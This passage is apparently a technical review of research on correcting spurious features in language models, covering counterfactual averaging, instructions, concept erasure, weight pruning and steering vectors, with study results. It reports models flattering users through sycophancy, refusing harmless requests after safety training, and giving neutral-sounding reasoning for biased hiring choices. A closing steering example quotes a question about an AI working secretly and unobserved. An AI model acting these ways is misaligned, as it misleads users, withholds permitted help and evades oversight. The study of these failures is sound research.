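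An instruction given only at test time did little to correct the model, even with the best wording the researchers found, which said that all reviews have a sentiment from 0 to 4 "regardless of category". The result was similar for Gemma 2B, which had learned to agree with users because every user in its training data proposed a correct solution. The researchers tried seven prompts warning that the user might be wrong, and even the best reduced the agreement only slightly.

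Describing the spurious feature during training worked much better. Wichers and colleagues added a sentence to each training prompt saying, for example, that reviews in the ambiance category have higher sentiment, and left it out at test time. The best of six wordings recovered most of the accuracy lost by training on correlated data. Sentences about food or shoe size did much worse, so the improvement depended on describing the right feature. Prompts that made the original model rely more on ambiance also tended to protect it better during training, with a correlation of 0.90.

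This technique resembles the half of focus instruction tuning that tells a model to use the spurious feature. Because the feature already agrees with the labels in the training data, the developer doesn't need to change any targets or annotate individual examples. The instruction also seems to limit when the model applies what it has learned. With a plain test prompt, the model relied less on ambiance than one trained without the instruction, but it relied on ambiance more when instructed to.

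The method requires the developer to know about the spurious feature before training. Small changes in the wording of the instruction can also matter. In the experiment with Gemma, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced agreement with wrong answers, but the same sentence beginning with "Respond" was much less effective. The researchers added these instructions while the model was learning from the correlated data. They did not apply focus instruction tuning to a model that had already learned the link between ambiance and sentiment.

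## Correcting a model that has already learned a spurious feature

Someone who has only a finished model cannot add instructions to its training data the way Wichers and colleagues did. If they know which feature is spurious, they can edit it out of the input, tell the model to ignore it, or erase it from the model's activations. If they don't know, they need a way to distinguish a spurious feature from the core one.

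### Averaging over edited inputs

Matton and colleagues propose counterfactual test-time augmentation, a three-step method that edits each input text and leaves the model unchanged.

1. For each value s of the spurious feature, a second model rewrites the text so that it has this value and is otherwise unchanged.
2. The original model gives its probability for the positive label on each rewrite.
3. The user averages these probabilities, with weights that add up to 1.

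In symbols,

f_w(x) = Σ_s w_s(x) · M(τ(x, s)),

where τ(x, s) is the rewrite with value s and M is the model's probability.

A biography of a woman and the same biography with a man's name and pronouns lead to the same two rewrites. They therefore get the same average however strongly the model relies on gender, as long as the weights don't depend on the original gender.

The accuracy of the average depends on the weights. The average equals the best invariant prediction f*(x), the probability that the content alone justifies, if the weight on each value s is P_train(S = s | X_Y), the share of training texts with the same content that had this value. In the earlier example, the content probability is 0.3 and the cue appears in 90% of positive and 10% of negative training texts, so the model predicts 0.79 with the cue and 0.05 without it. Among training texts with this content, 0.3 × 0.9 +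 0.7 × 0.1 = 34% contain the cue, so the weighted average is 0.34 × 0.79 + 0.66 × 0.05 ≈ 0.30, the content probability.

The 34% describes the training data and cannot be inferred from the model's answers. Suppose instead that the cue occurred in 96% of positive and 25% of negative training texts, and that the content justified a probability of 0.5. The model would again predict 0.79 with the cue and 0.05 without it, but the right average would be 0.5. The model's log-odds give only the sum of the content's term and the cue's, so raising the first and lowering the second by the same amount for every text would not change any answer. Under Matton and colleagues' assumptions, knowing the share of positive texts would be enough to determine the right average, but that share cannot be inferred from the model's answers either.

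A user who doesn't know the best weights can give every rewrite the same weight. The table shows the result for three texts. The cue again appears in 90% of positive and 10% of negative training texts.

| Content alone | Model with the cue | Model without it | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.05 | 0.42 |
| 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.74 |

The averages are in the right order because both of the model's predictions rise with the probability that the content justifies. Matton and colleagues prove that this holds for any fixed weights, so the averages have the same AUROC as the best invariant predictor. But the averages are wrong as probabilities, and here they are too close to one half.

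They can also be wrong in one direction. In the mathematics task at p = 0.95, only one of the three sentences went with wrong solutions in training. By the formula, the equal-weight average of the three therefore exceeds 50% unless the chance that a solution is right, based on its content, is below about 13%. A model could therefore rank the solutions well and still call most of the wrong ones correct.

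Matton and colleagues also estimate the best weights from the probability that the language model assigns to the text of each rewrite. This requires the model's text probabilities to match the training distribution. The rewrites must also differ in probability only because of the feature, and not because one of them is longer or clumsier. Three tests on unlabelled texts look for signs that the estimated weights are unnecessary or unreliable:

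1. If changing the feature shifts the log-odds by less than 0.5 on average, all weightings give nearly the same prediction, so there is little to gain from estimating the weights.
2. If one value gets more than 80% of the weight on the median text, the rewriting model may be producing more natural text for that value.
3. Texts whose content points to the positive label should put more weight on the value that goes with that label. If the rank correlation between the two is below 0.5, the text probabilities and the predictions probably reflect different links between feature and label.

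If any test fails, the procedure falls back on equal weights. The weights can still be wrong when all three tests pass.

The table gives the average AUROC of the six models on the reversed test sets, after fine-tuning at p = 0.95. "Selected" means that the three tests determined which of the two kinds of weights was used.

| Method | Maths, all tokens | Maths, answer only | Occupation, all tokens | Occupation, answer only |
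|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.062 | 0.077 | 0.271 | 0.378 |
| Equal weights | 0.700 | 0.676 | 0.913 | 0.945 |
| Estimated weights | 0.745 | 0.654 | 0.930 | 0.814 |
| Selected | 0.725 | 0.676 | 0.930 | 0.945 |
| Fine-tuning on balanced data | 0.688 | 0.791 | 0.938 | 0.945 |

On the biographies, editing the input worked about as well as balanced training, without labelled data or access to the model's weights. On mathematics, it did much worse for the models trained on answers alone, with 52.1% accuracy compared with 71.5% after balanced training. Equal weights tend to bias predictions toward "correct", which could explain much of this gap but not the lower AUROC, since fixed weights preserve the ranking. These models had probably learned less about the solutions themselves, as the earlier tests with the "unsure" sentence also suggested, and averaging can't make up for that because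 it only removes the cue's contribution.

Estimated weights worked better than balanced training for the models trained on all tokens of the mathematics data. Matton and colleagues suspect that the weights act as a second prediction. The opinion usually matched the label in training, so the model assigns a higher probability to a rewrite whose opinion agrees with what the solution suggests.

The method also raised the AUROC of models that had not been fine-tuned, from 0.113 to 0.609 on the reversed mathematics set and from 0.762 to 0.792 on the biographies. But on test sets that matched the training data, where the correlation still held, it lowered the fine-tuned models' AUROC from 0.961 to 0.725 on mathematics and from 0.988 to 0.921 on occupations (all tokens). It is therefore worth using only if one expects the link between feature and label to change.

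Both features in these tests were easy to edit. The opinion is a separate sentence, and the researchers kept only paralegal biographies that Claude Opus could rewrite in male, female and gender-neutral versions. It would be harder to rewrite a premise and hypothesis in another genre without changing the logical relation between them.

### Telling a model to ignore the feature

Writing an instruction takes less work than producing a set of rewrites, and newer models might follow it better than the untuned Mistral did. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested this on GPT-4.1 and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They wrote 65 scenarios in which someone must decide for or against a person, for example on a loan or a promotion. Each scenario had eight versions, one for each combination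 of two genders and four races, plus a blinded version that mentioned neither gender nor race. The table shows how far, on average, the model's log-odds of "yes" were from its log-odds on the blinded version.

| Added instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |

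Every instruction moved the answers further from the blinded ones. This distance also grows when an instruction makes a model say "yes" more readily to everyone, so it does not by itself show that discrimination increased. The systematic differences between groups mostly shrank, although both models still favoured Black people under all three instructions, and Qwen still favoured women under two of them. The instructions therefore helped somewhat if the aim is to treat groups more equally, but not if the aim is to make the models decide as they would have without the demographic information.

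Putting a redacted version of the scenario into the conversation and asking the model to consider only that version removed the significant group differences. The answers still differed from the blinded answers by 3.81 (Qwen) and 7.25 (GPT-4.1), perhaps because the original scenario remained in the conversation. Sending the redacted scenario to a fresh copy of the model and showing the first copy the reply worked on both measures. This is close to the variant of Matton and colleagues' method that gives all the weight to a neutral rewrite.

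The models seldom did this well on their own. When they were given a tool for querying a fresh copy and told to ignore race and gender, Qwen used the tool in 30% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 24%. When told not to discriminate, they almost never used it. Qwen also left gendered pronouns in most of its queries. A developer would do better to redact the text and use the fresh copy's answer directly.

Christian and Mazor ran a similar test of agreement with the user. Each of the 60 disputes gave both parties' full accounts, and only the labels showed which party was the user. Labeling a party as the user raised the log-odds that the model would side with them by 16.1 for Qwen and 9.3 for GPT-4.1. No instruction brought Qwen's figure below 11. For GPT-4.1, two of the instructions reduced the effect to between 2.5 and 6.6, but telling it not to be sycophantic produced a bias of 5.9 against the user.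 That instruction evidently changed how the model used the label without making the model ignore it.

*SWAY* (2026) also found, in tests of six models on three datasets, that a plain instruction against sycophancy sometimes made it worse. A prompt that led the model through counterfactual reasoning brought measured sycophancy close to zero in most cases. This seems to conflict with Christian and Mazor's result, where telling models to imagine they didn't know someone's race or gender was the worst of the three instructions. The difference may be that the prompt in *SWAY* had the model write out its reasoning, while Christian and Mazor's models had to answer in a single word. Written reasoning may also have helped the image models that first described the misleading features.

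An instruction can also work in a simple test and fail in a realistic one. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had models screen job candidates and tested four anti-bias instructions. With short scenarios or plain résumés, the instructions left little bias. They then added details such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Under the same instructions, models including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash now consistently favoured Black over white candidates and women over men, with interview rates differing by up to 12%. When the models wrote out their reasoning, they gave neutral-sounding grounds for these decisions.

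GPT-4.1 and the models in Karvonen and Marks's study are no longer the strongest available in late 2026, and newer models may follow such instructions better. A test would need realistic prompts and a blinded baseline to show that they do.

### Erasing a concept from the activations

Karvonen and Marks also tried to stop the model from using race and gender at all. Their method, affine concept editing, needs access to the activations, so they applied it only to open models. To find a direction for gender, they average the activations at each layer over texts about men and over texts about women, and take the difference between the two averages. They divide this difference by the standard deviation of each activation and scale the result to length 1. With u for this direction and b for the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along it, the edit replaces an activation v with

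v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)·u.

The position of v′ along u is always b, so this direction no longer distinguishes men from women. A steering vector adds the same amount to every activation, so the difference between the groups remains. Setting the position to zero instead of the midpoint is simpler, but it badly damaged some models, including Gemma-3, which could no longer give valid answers.

The edit reduced the differences in interview rates to under 1% in most settings and under 2.5% in all of them. Average acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8%. Scores on the MMLU questions fell by less than 0.5% for Gemma-2 and Mistral-24B and by 1% to 3.7% for Gemma-3. The edit worked on real résumés in much longer prompts, even though the researchers had found the directions using short synthetic scenarios.

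Erasing race from the model also worked when the résumés did not state anyone's race. Some models treated candidates differently depending on whether they belonged to an alumni network of Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, or of Georgetown or Emory. The edit for race reduced this difference. Rewriting names and pronouns would have left the college in place, so erasure can cover indirect cues that rewriting misses. But erasure also removes race from every decision the edited model makes, including any for which race is relevant.

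Race and gender may be unusually easy to erase. *One Bias After Another* (2026) applied a similar method to five reward models, using a direction that separates agreement with a user's suggested answer from disagreement. The paper measured how often a model that had preferred the right answer switched when the user suggested a wrong one. This rate fell significantly in 12 of the 20 combinations of model and question set and rose significantly in one. For one 8-billion-parameter model, it fell from 36.5% to 16.0% on a set of varied reasoning tasks. For another of the same size, it fell from 50.0% to 36.2% on MMLU but rose from 75.6% to 88.7% on multiple-choice arithmetic problems.

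Agreement is harder to isolate, because whether a model should agree depends on whether the user is right. The direction that represents agreement may also encode information about the answer, so removing it could affect different questions differently. Erasure works best if the model represents the feature along a few directions that encode little else.

### Corrections that do not need the feature's name

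Averaging, instructions and erasure all require a person to identify the spurious feature. Other methods look for signs of spuriousness that can be detected without knowing the feature.

Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, look for it in the weights. They subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and split the change in each matrix by singular value decomposition,

ΔW = W_tuned − W_base = Σ_i σ_i · u_i v_iᵀ,

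into simple matrices ordered by their size σ_i. They then keep the largest ones, discard the rest and add the result back to the original weights. This takes no further training. The assumption is that fine-tuning puts what it learns about the task into the large components, while weaker regularities, including spurious ones, end up in the small ones.

They tested three models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on four datasets, including CivilComments, a collection of online comments in which those that mention certain identity groups are often labeled "toxic". They measured the gap in accuracy between examples where the spurious feature agrees with the label and examples where it does not. Discarding 80% to 95% of the components reduced this gap by 23% to 68% across all 12 combinations of model and dataset, while accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points. The abstract describes the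 best result, on CivilComments, as a reduction of up to fivefold, but the largest reduction reported within that limit on accuracy, 68%, is about threefold.

Discarding the largest components or a random selection worked less well, so the order of the components matters. But removing most of the change also moves the model back toward its original state, and Sun and Troitskii acknowledge that they can't say how much of the improvement comes from this. The tests also used more knowledge of the feature than the method requires in principle. The researchers chose the best share of components for each model and dataset by measuring the gap, which requires knowing which examples belong to which group. Without such labels, a developer would have to guess how much to discard. A developer who fine-tuned with LoRA may not benefit at all, since models trained with LoRA at various ranks kept nearly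 the full gap on CivilComments.

The assumption may not hold in general, because an easily extracted spurious feature, of the kind Hermann and colleagues studied, might well produce some of the largest changes in the weights.

The method of Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, judges training examples by their gradients, which show how each example would change the weights. It acts during training, so a developer with a faulty model would have to train again. One sign of a spurious feature is that an example's gradient points in a different direction from the gradient on a separate validation set. The other is that most of the gradient comes from the tokens of the answer and little from the reasoning before it. With A for the cosine between the two gradients and R for the answer's share, the score and weight of an example are

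S = max(0, 0.3 − A) + max(0, R − 0.5), w = exp(−3S).

An example with A = −0.1 and R = 0.7 has a score of 0.6 and gets only 17% of its normal weight. When A is low, the method also subtracts the gradient's component along the validation gradient. This makes sense if that component points the wrong way, but when A is between 0 and 0.3, the subtraction discards something useful.

Cao and colleagues tested this on a transformer with 3.2 million parameters, about a thousandth the size of a small modern language model. In one of three synthetic tasks, the model must judge whether a + b is at least 10, and the spurious rule is whether a is at least 5. The labels followed the spurious rule in 70% of the training examples and the true rule in 30%. Averaged over the tasks, accuracy on examples where the two rules conflict rose from 19.4% with ordinary training to 87.9%. The paper's search over settings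 gives 74.2% for what appears to be the same configuration, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

More importantly, the method got its information about the true rule from 500 validation examples, all of which followed that rule. It favours training examples that agree with them, so someone had to know the rule, or at least collect data in which it always held. Simply training on those 500 examples would show how much the gradient scores add, but none of the eleven comparison methods did this.

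*DeShortcut-Align* (Liu, Sun et al., 2026) deals with two kinds of cue that a model may learn in safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests. The model may learn to refuse whenever it sees a word such as "exploit", even in a harmless question about computer security. It may also associate refusal with the chat template, the fixed markers around a user's message, and become less safe without them.

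The method finds trigger words by masking each word of a harmful request in turn and measuring how much the probability of refusal changes. GPT-4o then writes harmless requests containing the most influential words, and the model trains on helpful answers to them. To reduce reliance on the template, the method blocks the model's attention to the template markers in a second pass and trains it to give the same safe answer. The developer does not have to list the trigger words, but the method assumes that the template never affects whether a request is harmful and that the requests GPT-4o writes are harmless.

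A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning refused 31.0% of harmless requests, down from 74.3% with ordinary safety training but still far above the original model's 1.7%. With supervised training, omitting the template reduced the rate of successful defence by an average of 3.6 points, compared with 12.8 before. Some safety was lost when the template was in place, as the rate of successful defence fell from 99.9% to 97.1% with reinforcement learning and from 90.2% to 86.1% with supervised training.

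Tests that removed one part of the method at a time showed that each part mainly corrects its own cue. Without the harmless requests, the model trained with reinforcement learning still refused 70.0% of harmless questions. Without the second pass, the same model's template gap was 12.9 points instead of 3.6.

In supervised training, adding harmless requests built around randomly chosen words reduced wrongful refusals from 48.7% to 35.3%, while building them around influential words reduced wrongful refusals to 28.0%. About two thirds of the improvement therefore came from adding harmless requests, even without searching for influential words, although random words also reduced safety more. These requests help mainly by supplying cases the original training data lacked, in which an alarming word appears without harmful intent.

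### When two features always agree

Such cases are necessary because training data does not always determine which feature is the core one. Suppose every positive film review in a dataset contains "Bayesian" and every negative one contains "Pineapple". The table lists the four combinations of sentiment and word, and the label each would get under two rules.

| Sentiment | Keyword | In the training data | Label if sentiment decides | Label if the keyword decides |
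|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Bayesian | yes | positive | positive |
| Positive | Pineapple | no | positive | negative |
| Negative | Bayesian | no | negative | positive |
| Negative | Pineapple | yes | negative | negative |

Both rules fit every training example and differ only in the second and third rows, which are missing from the training data. Any method that uses only these data, even one that inspects the trained model's weights or gradients, produces the same classifier whichever rule is true, because the data are the same in both cases. If that classifier is right about the two missing rows under one rule, it is wrong about them under the other. A larger sample of the same kind would not help. Unlabelled reviews from the missing rows would show that one feature can occur without the other, but not which one the label depends on.

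Labelled examples from the missing rows would settle the question, but one row may not be enough. Two other rules also fit the training data: a review is positive only if both features indicate it, or it is positive if either does. A positive label in the second row rules out the keyword rule, but only an example from the third row can rule out the possibility that either feature is sufficient.

Sun and Troitskii added a marker to every negative film review in a training set and to none of the positive ones. Fine-tuning on this set reduced the 0.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from about 87% to about 51% on a test set in which the marker was uninformative, close to the 50% expected of a model that uses only the marker. The sentiment of the training reviews also matched their labels, although Sun and Troitskii describe the marker as the only signal the model could learn. The model relied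 on the marker, probably because it was easier to extract. Discarding components of the weight change helped only by returning the model to its original state.

Even identifying the marker might not have been enough to correct this model. If the model gives a probability near 1 without the marker and near 0 with it, regardless of the review's content, averaging the two probabilities gives about 0.5 for every review. Matton and colleagues rule out this case by assuming that every value of the spurious feature occurs with every label in training. The original model was a better starting point because it had already learned to recognise sentiment in pre-training.

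When the features disagree on some training examples, the data provide evidence about which rule is true, but that evidence can favour the wrong one. In Cao and colleagues' training data, the spurious rule fits more of the labels than the true rule does. Without the validation set, one could reasonably treat the exceptions to the spurious rule as labelling errors.

Data from several sources can help if the link between the spurious feature and the label varies between them, because a method can then prefer the rule that works equally well in all of them. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, two methods of this type raised accuracy on the conflicting examples from 19.4% to about 34%, and a third did not improve it. Such methods assume that the model should use any stable correlation. If film reviewers on every available site mentioned "Bayesian" only when they liked a film, the keyword's correlation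 with the label would be as stable as sentiment's, and someone would still have to decide whether the keyword should affect the answer.

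## Whether focus-tuned models can use or ignore features they were not trained on

A developer can't list in advance every feature that users will want a model to use or ignore. Lamb and colleagues claim that focus instruction tuning also works for features that weren't named in its training instructions. Their best evidence involves social stereotypes, which the models had probably already learned in pre-training.

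"Unseen" can mean four different things. The table lists them from easiest to hardest.

| What is new | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The phrasing of the instruction | Paraphrased focus instructions | Almost no change |
| A value of a trained feature | New genres in SMNLI | Over 80% when told to use the logical relation, low when told to use genre |
| A feature of a trained kind | New social attributes in BBQ | 83% to 85% when told to use the attribute, compared with 94% to 97% for trained attributes |
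| A feature that overlaps with trained ones | A new heuristic in SHANS | Lower accuracy than on trained heuristics |

Only the last two rows involve a feature that no training instruction named.

### New phrasings and new genres

Paraphrasing the focus instructions hardly affected accuracy, so the models had not just memorised the ten phrasings used for each type of instruction in training. But a paraphrase refers to the same features, so this result doesn't show whether the models can use or ignore new ones.

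The new genres in SMNLI gave two very different results. When told to answer from the logical relation, the models were right more than 80% of the time. They can therefore still do inference on unfamiliar kinds of text, but this is a weak test of whether they can ignore genre, because training had not linked the new genres to any label. The models had little to ignore, except where a new genre resembled an old one.

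The models scored poorly when told to answer from genre. Scoring this test requires choosing a correct label for each new genre, and neither the training data nor the prompt shows the model which label was chosen. Suppose the three new genres each have a different correct label, and a model recognises all three genres but has to guess which label goes with which. If it gives each genre a different label, it has a one in six chance of scoring 100%, a one in two chance of getting exactly one genre right, and a one in three chance of scoring 0%. Its expected score is one third, even though it follows the instruction perfectly.

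The low score is therefore not evidence that steering failed or that it worked. The task as scored was impossible, and a model that ignored the instruction and kept using the logical relation would also match the genre's label about a third of the time on balanced data.

One could distinguish these two models without knowing the pairing by taking a premise from a new genre and replacing its hypothesis with one that has a different logical relation to the premise. A model that answers from genre should keep the same label, while a model that answers from the logical relation should change it.

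### New social stereotypes

BBQ allows a better test because its pairings reflect common stereotypes rather than arbitrary associations. A model may know a stereotype about older people even if no training example mentioned age. aiXamine's *BBQ*, which describes a fairness test that samples from the dataset, lists nine attributes: age, disability, gender, nationality, appearance, race, religion, sexuality and socio-economic status. Lamb and colleagues trained their models with instructions about six social attributes and held out three others.

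When told to ignore a held-out attribute, the focus-tuned models scored about 0.97 to 0.98, and models with ordinary fine-tuning scored 0.98 to 0.99. The focus-tuned models' high scores are therefore not good evidence of transfer, because a model can do well on this test without using the instruction, as with trained attributes.

Instructing a model to focus on a held-out attribute is more informative because the target is the stereotyped answer, which often differs from the right one. The table shows focus accuracy for this instruction. The last two columns give this report's estimate of how often each model identified the stereotyped answer without guessing.

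| Model | Trained attributes | Held-out attributes | Trained, without guessing | Held-out, without guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.941 | 0.852 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Llama | 0.943 | 0.832 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| Vicuna | 0.966 | 0.835 | 0.93 | 0.67 |

"Cannot answer" is never the stereotyped answer, so a model that had learned only to name one of the two people would be right half the time. The estimate corrects for this guessing. If a model identifies the stereotyped answer on a share k of questions and otherwise picks one of the two people at random, its accuracy is a = k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 2a − 1. By this measure, the models lost about a fifth to a quarter of their ability to identify the stereotyped answer on the new attributes.

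Focus-tuned models still perform substantially better on held-out attributes than models trained without focus instructions. Lamb and colleagues fine-tuned control models on the same labels but left the focus instructions out of the prompts. When told to focus on an attribute, these models scored only 0.32 to 0.39, about the same as random guessing among three options. They had also seen stereotyped answers in training, so exposure to such answers can't explain the focus-tuned models' success. If the control's range is used as the baseline for both trained and held-out attributes, 77% to 86% of the improvement carried over to the held-out ones.

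The focus-tuned models also could not have given the same answers under both instructions. Their accuracies for ignoring and using a held-out attribute add up to at least 1.80. If they had given the same answers, the right answer would have to be the stereotyped one on at least 80% of the questions, and the control models could have scored about 0.8 just by giving the right answers.

Accuracy on trained attributes also seems to be a poor predictor of transfer. Of the three models, Vicuna was the most accurate on trained attributes, but its accuracy dropped the most on held-out ones, where it did about as well as Llama.

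### What carries over to a new stereotype

To use a held-out attribute, a model must have learned both that the instruction calls for a stereotyped answer and what the stereotype is. Focus instruction tuning can teach it what the instruction calls for, but the stereotype must come from elsewhere, most likely pre-training. The models could not have learned a similar association for the new genres in SMNLI, because no pre-training text would pair the genre "verbatim" with a particular logical relation. This could explain why the models could use new attributes but not new genres, even if they had learned to switch features equally well in both datasets.

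A more general rule might also be enough to produce stereotyped answers. According to a copy of the dataset's description on AlphaNeural, each BBQ example comes with a negative question and a non-negative one. A model could learn to name the person from the lower-status group when the question is negative and the other person when it is not. This would often give the stereotyped answer for race, disability or socio-economic status, even if the model had not learned the particular stereotype. The model would then be applying one trained feature, social status, to new groups, which is closer to handling a new value of that feature than to handling a new feature.

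Two further tests could help separate these explanations. The first is to prompt the original model, before any tuning, for the answer each stereotype suggests. If the focus-tuned model makes most of its errors where the original model fails to identify that answer, then knowledge of stereotypes limits transfer, not the ability to switch. The second is to invent groups and describe a stereotype about them in the prompt, choosing stereotypes that don't follow from the groups' status. The model would then have all the information it needs, and it couldn't get the answer from pre-training or a rule about status.

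BBQ's ambiguous questions could show what kind of mistake the models make. In one example on AlphaNeural, a book club has two organisers, aged 78 and 22. The ambiguous version gives no more information, so the right answer is that one cannot tell. The unambiguous version adds that the older organiser greeted everyone eagerly and the younger one held back. If a model is told to focus on age and still answers "Cannot answer" to the ambiguous version, it has failed to switch to using age, whereas if it names the wrong person, it has switched but has the stereotype wrong. In the unambiguous version, both mistakes can lead to the same answer, so overall accuracy doesn't distinguish them.

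Lamb and colleagues also made a free-text version of BBQ, called BBQ-NLG, in which the model writes its answer instead of choosing an option. This is closer to how people use language models, and the model no longer has a fixed list of permitted answers to help it. But free text changes only the form of the answer, not the features, so success on BBQ-NLG with trained attributes would not show whether a model can handle new ones. Free-text answers are also harder to score, because a person or program has to judge whether each one agrees with the focus label.

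Their comparison of Qwen models of different sizes is similarly hard to interpret. Larger models tend to have learned more about the world and to follow instructions better. A larger model could therefore score higher on held-out attributes because it has learned more stereotypes, because it is better at applying a familiar kind of instruction to a new attribute, or for both reasons. Testing beforehand which stereotypes each model has learned would help here too.

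### Heuristics that contain one another

The hardest case is a new feature that overlaps with trained ones. SHANS consists of premises and hypotheses that fit three heuristics, each of which treats a resemblance between the two sentences as a sign of entailment:

- Lexical overlap: every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise.
- Subsequence: the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise.
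- Constituent: the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as a clause.

The three invented pairs below show how the heuristics are related. The premise does not entail the hypothesis in any of them.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The guide thanked the guard. | The guard thanked the guide. | yes | no | no |
| The guide near the statue smiled. | The statue smiled. | yes | yes | no |
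| If the museum closes early, the guide goes home. | The museum closes early. | yes | yes | yes |

The last pair fits all three heuristics because each heuristic after the first is a special case of the one before it. A clause of the premise is also a series of consecutive words from the premise, and any such series contains only words that appear in the premise.

When Lamb and colleagues held out the subsequence heuristic, accuracy on it fell. This is the clearest sign that transfer has limits, but the cause is hard to identify because the heuristics overlap. Every constituent pair is also a subsequence pair, so the training data included examples of subsequences and lacked only instructions that named the heuristic.

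The overlap also makes it unclear what an instruction to use one heuristic should mean. In the museum pair, if all three heuristics go with the same label, the model can answer correctly by using any of them, so a correct answer would not show that it had identified the subsequence. If they go with different labels, the pair has up to three focus labels, and the model has to determine which of the three heuristics the instruction refers to. An instruction to ignore a heuristic is easier to interpret, because the logical relation determines the answer whichever heuristic is named.

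Careful sampling can't fully solve this. The pair about the statue separates the subsequence heuristic from the constituent heuristic, but every pair with a subsequence also has lexical overlap, so those two features can't be made independent the way genre and the logical relation can. A lower score on SHANS could therefore come from a failure to understand the new name, confusion with the trained heuristics, or both.

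BBQ offers a more natural test of overlap. Its description on AlphaNeural lists two combined categories, race with gender and race with socio-economic status. One could train a model on the separate attributes and then tell it to use or ignore a combination. Users might well make such requests, and the stereotype about a combination need not follow from the stereotypes about its parts.

### How varied the training must be

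A study of image classification suggests why transfer might work within BBQ but fail elsewhere. In *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to learn a classification task from labelled examples in the input, with no further weight updates. They asked whether a model could learn in this way to ignore a spurious feature, and whether it could then do so on a new task.

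The experiments began with a single task, telling land birds from water birds, with the background as the spurious feature. A transformer with 80 million parameters was trained on 2 million sequences, each containing 512 labelled images. In each class, 10% of the images had the background typical of the other class. A separate, pre-trained network first converted the images into lists of numbers.

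The model did not learn from the examples. On the combination of bird and background where it did worst, it was about as accurate with 2 examples as with 512. The rule for telling the birds apart was the same in every training sequence, so the model could store the rule in its weights and apply it without using the examples. A focus-tuned model trained on only one spurious feature can likewise store what the word "keyword" refers to.

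Harutyunyan and colleagues shuffled the numbers representing each image, using the same order within a sequence but a different order for each sequence. This made the stored rule useless, so the model had to work out a new one from the examples. They also changed the images to classify so that background no longer went with the type of bird, although it still did in the labelled examples. A model that picked up the background rule from the examples would therefore make errors during training and learn to avoid the rule.

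The second change, to the images being classified, helped more when the model could easily detect the background. In the original data, a linear classifier could identify the type of bird about 95% of the time but the background only about 65% of the time. Changing the images made little difference there once the researchers had shuffled the numbers. When they added a strong background signal that a linear classifier could read perfectly, the change made a large difference. This fits Hermann and colleagues' findings on availability. A model's success in ignoring a faint feature is therefore little evidence that it could ignore an obvious one.

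On the bird task, the model with both changes matched and sometimes outperformed standard methods, including one designed to protect the worst-performing group. It could also learn other tasks from examples if they had no spurious feature, but it failed on new tasks that had one. Learning a new task and ignoring a new spurious feature were evidently separate abilities, and only the first carried over from training on one task.

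The researchers then trained a model on many synthetic tasks with different spurious features. They also told it the value of the spurious feature in each example, and sometimes asked it to repeat the label of an earlier example, which encourages a model to look things up in its input. It generalised perfectly to unseen tasks whose data arose in a similar way. When the data might arise differently, its success depended on how severe the spurious correlation was, and it was more brittle under severe shifts than conventional training methods. Harutyunyan and colleagues cite similar findings from earlier work on regression, where models trained on too few tasks, or on a limited set of function types, failed to generalise beyond them.

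The comparison with focus instruction tuning is loose because these transformers had no pre-training on language. A language model has already learned what "religion" or "genre" means and can use the name of a feature it has never been trained to ignore. Even so, BBQ's held-out attributes are a favourable case by this standard, because training covered six attributes instead of one and the new attributes appear in the same kind of question, with two people and three options. An instruction to ignore the politeness of a customer's email would be much less similar to the training data. Training a model on one dataset and giving it focus instructions on another would be a closer test of that request, but none of the tests above does this.

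The shuffling also suggests a way to improve focus instruction tuning. In SMNLI, each genre is always paired with the same label, so the model can memorise the pairing. A developer could instead choose a new pairing at random for each training example and state it in the prompt. The model would have to read the pairing from the prompt, as Harutyunyan and colleagues' model had to read the rule from its examples. At test time, the prompt could give the label for a genre that never appeared in training, and a low score would mean the model had failed to follow the instruction.

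## Whether activation steering carries over to new prompts and new concepts

Activation steering ordinarily requires a new vector for each feature, whereas a focus-tuned model can respond, with some loss in performance, to a social attribute that no training instruction named. To avoid building each vector separately, some researchers have trained networks that produce the intervention from a written description. These networks carry over to new concepts, but they were tested on making a model express a concept in its writing, which is a different task from making it ignore a feature of the input.

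### Building a steering vector from pairs

The standard method, contrastive activation addition, starts from pairs of prompts that differ only in the answer. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, used questions with two options. One asks whether the model would say "I can maximize my goals better by being secretive and working unobserved", with "No" as option A and "Yes" as option B. The behaviour in question is believing that no human is watching, so B is the positive answer. The researchers add each letter to the prompt in turn and record the activations at that letter in one layer. If a(x, y) is the activation for question x with answer y, the steering vector is the average difference over n questions,

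v = (1/n) Σ [a(x, y₊) − a(x, y₋)].

To steer the model, they add a multiple of this vector to the activation h at the last token of a new prompt:

h′ = h + λ·v.

A positive λ should make the behaviour more likely, and a negative one less likely.

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 for an answer that shows the behaviour (the positive answer) and −1 for one that doesn't. The second is 3 for the letter A and −3 for B. When A is the positive answer, the difference is (1, 3) − (−1, −3) = (2, 6). When B is the positive answer, it is (1, −3) − (−1, 3) = (2, −6). The average difference vector therefore depends on how often A is the positive answer. The last column of the table shows the result of adding half this vector to the activation (−0.4, 0).

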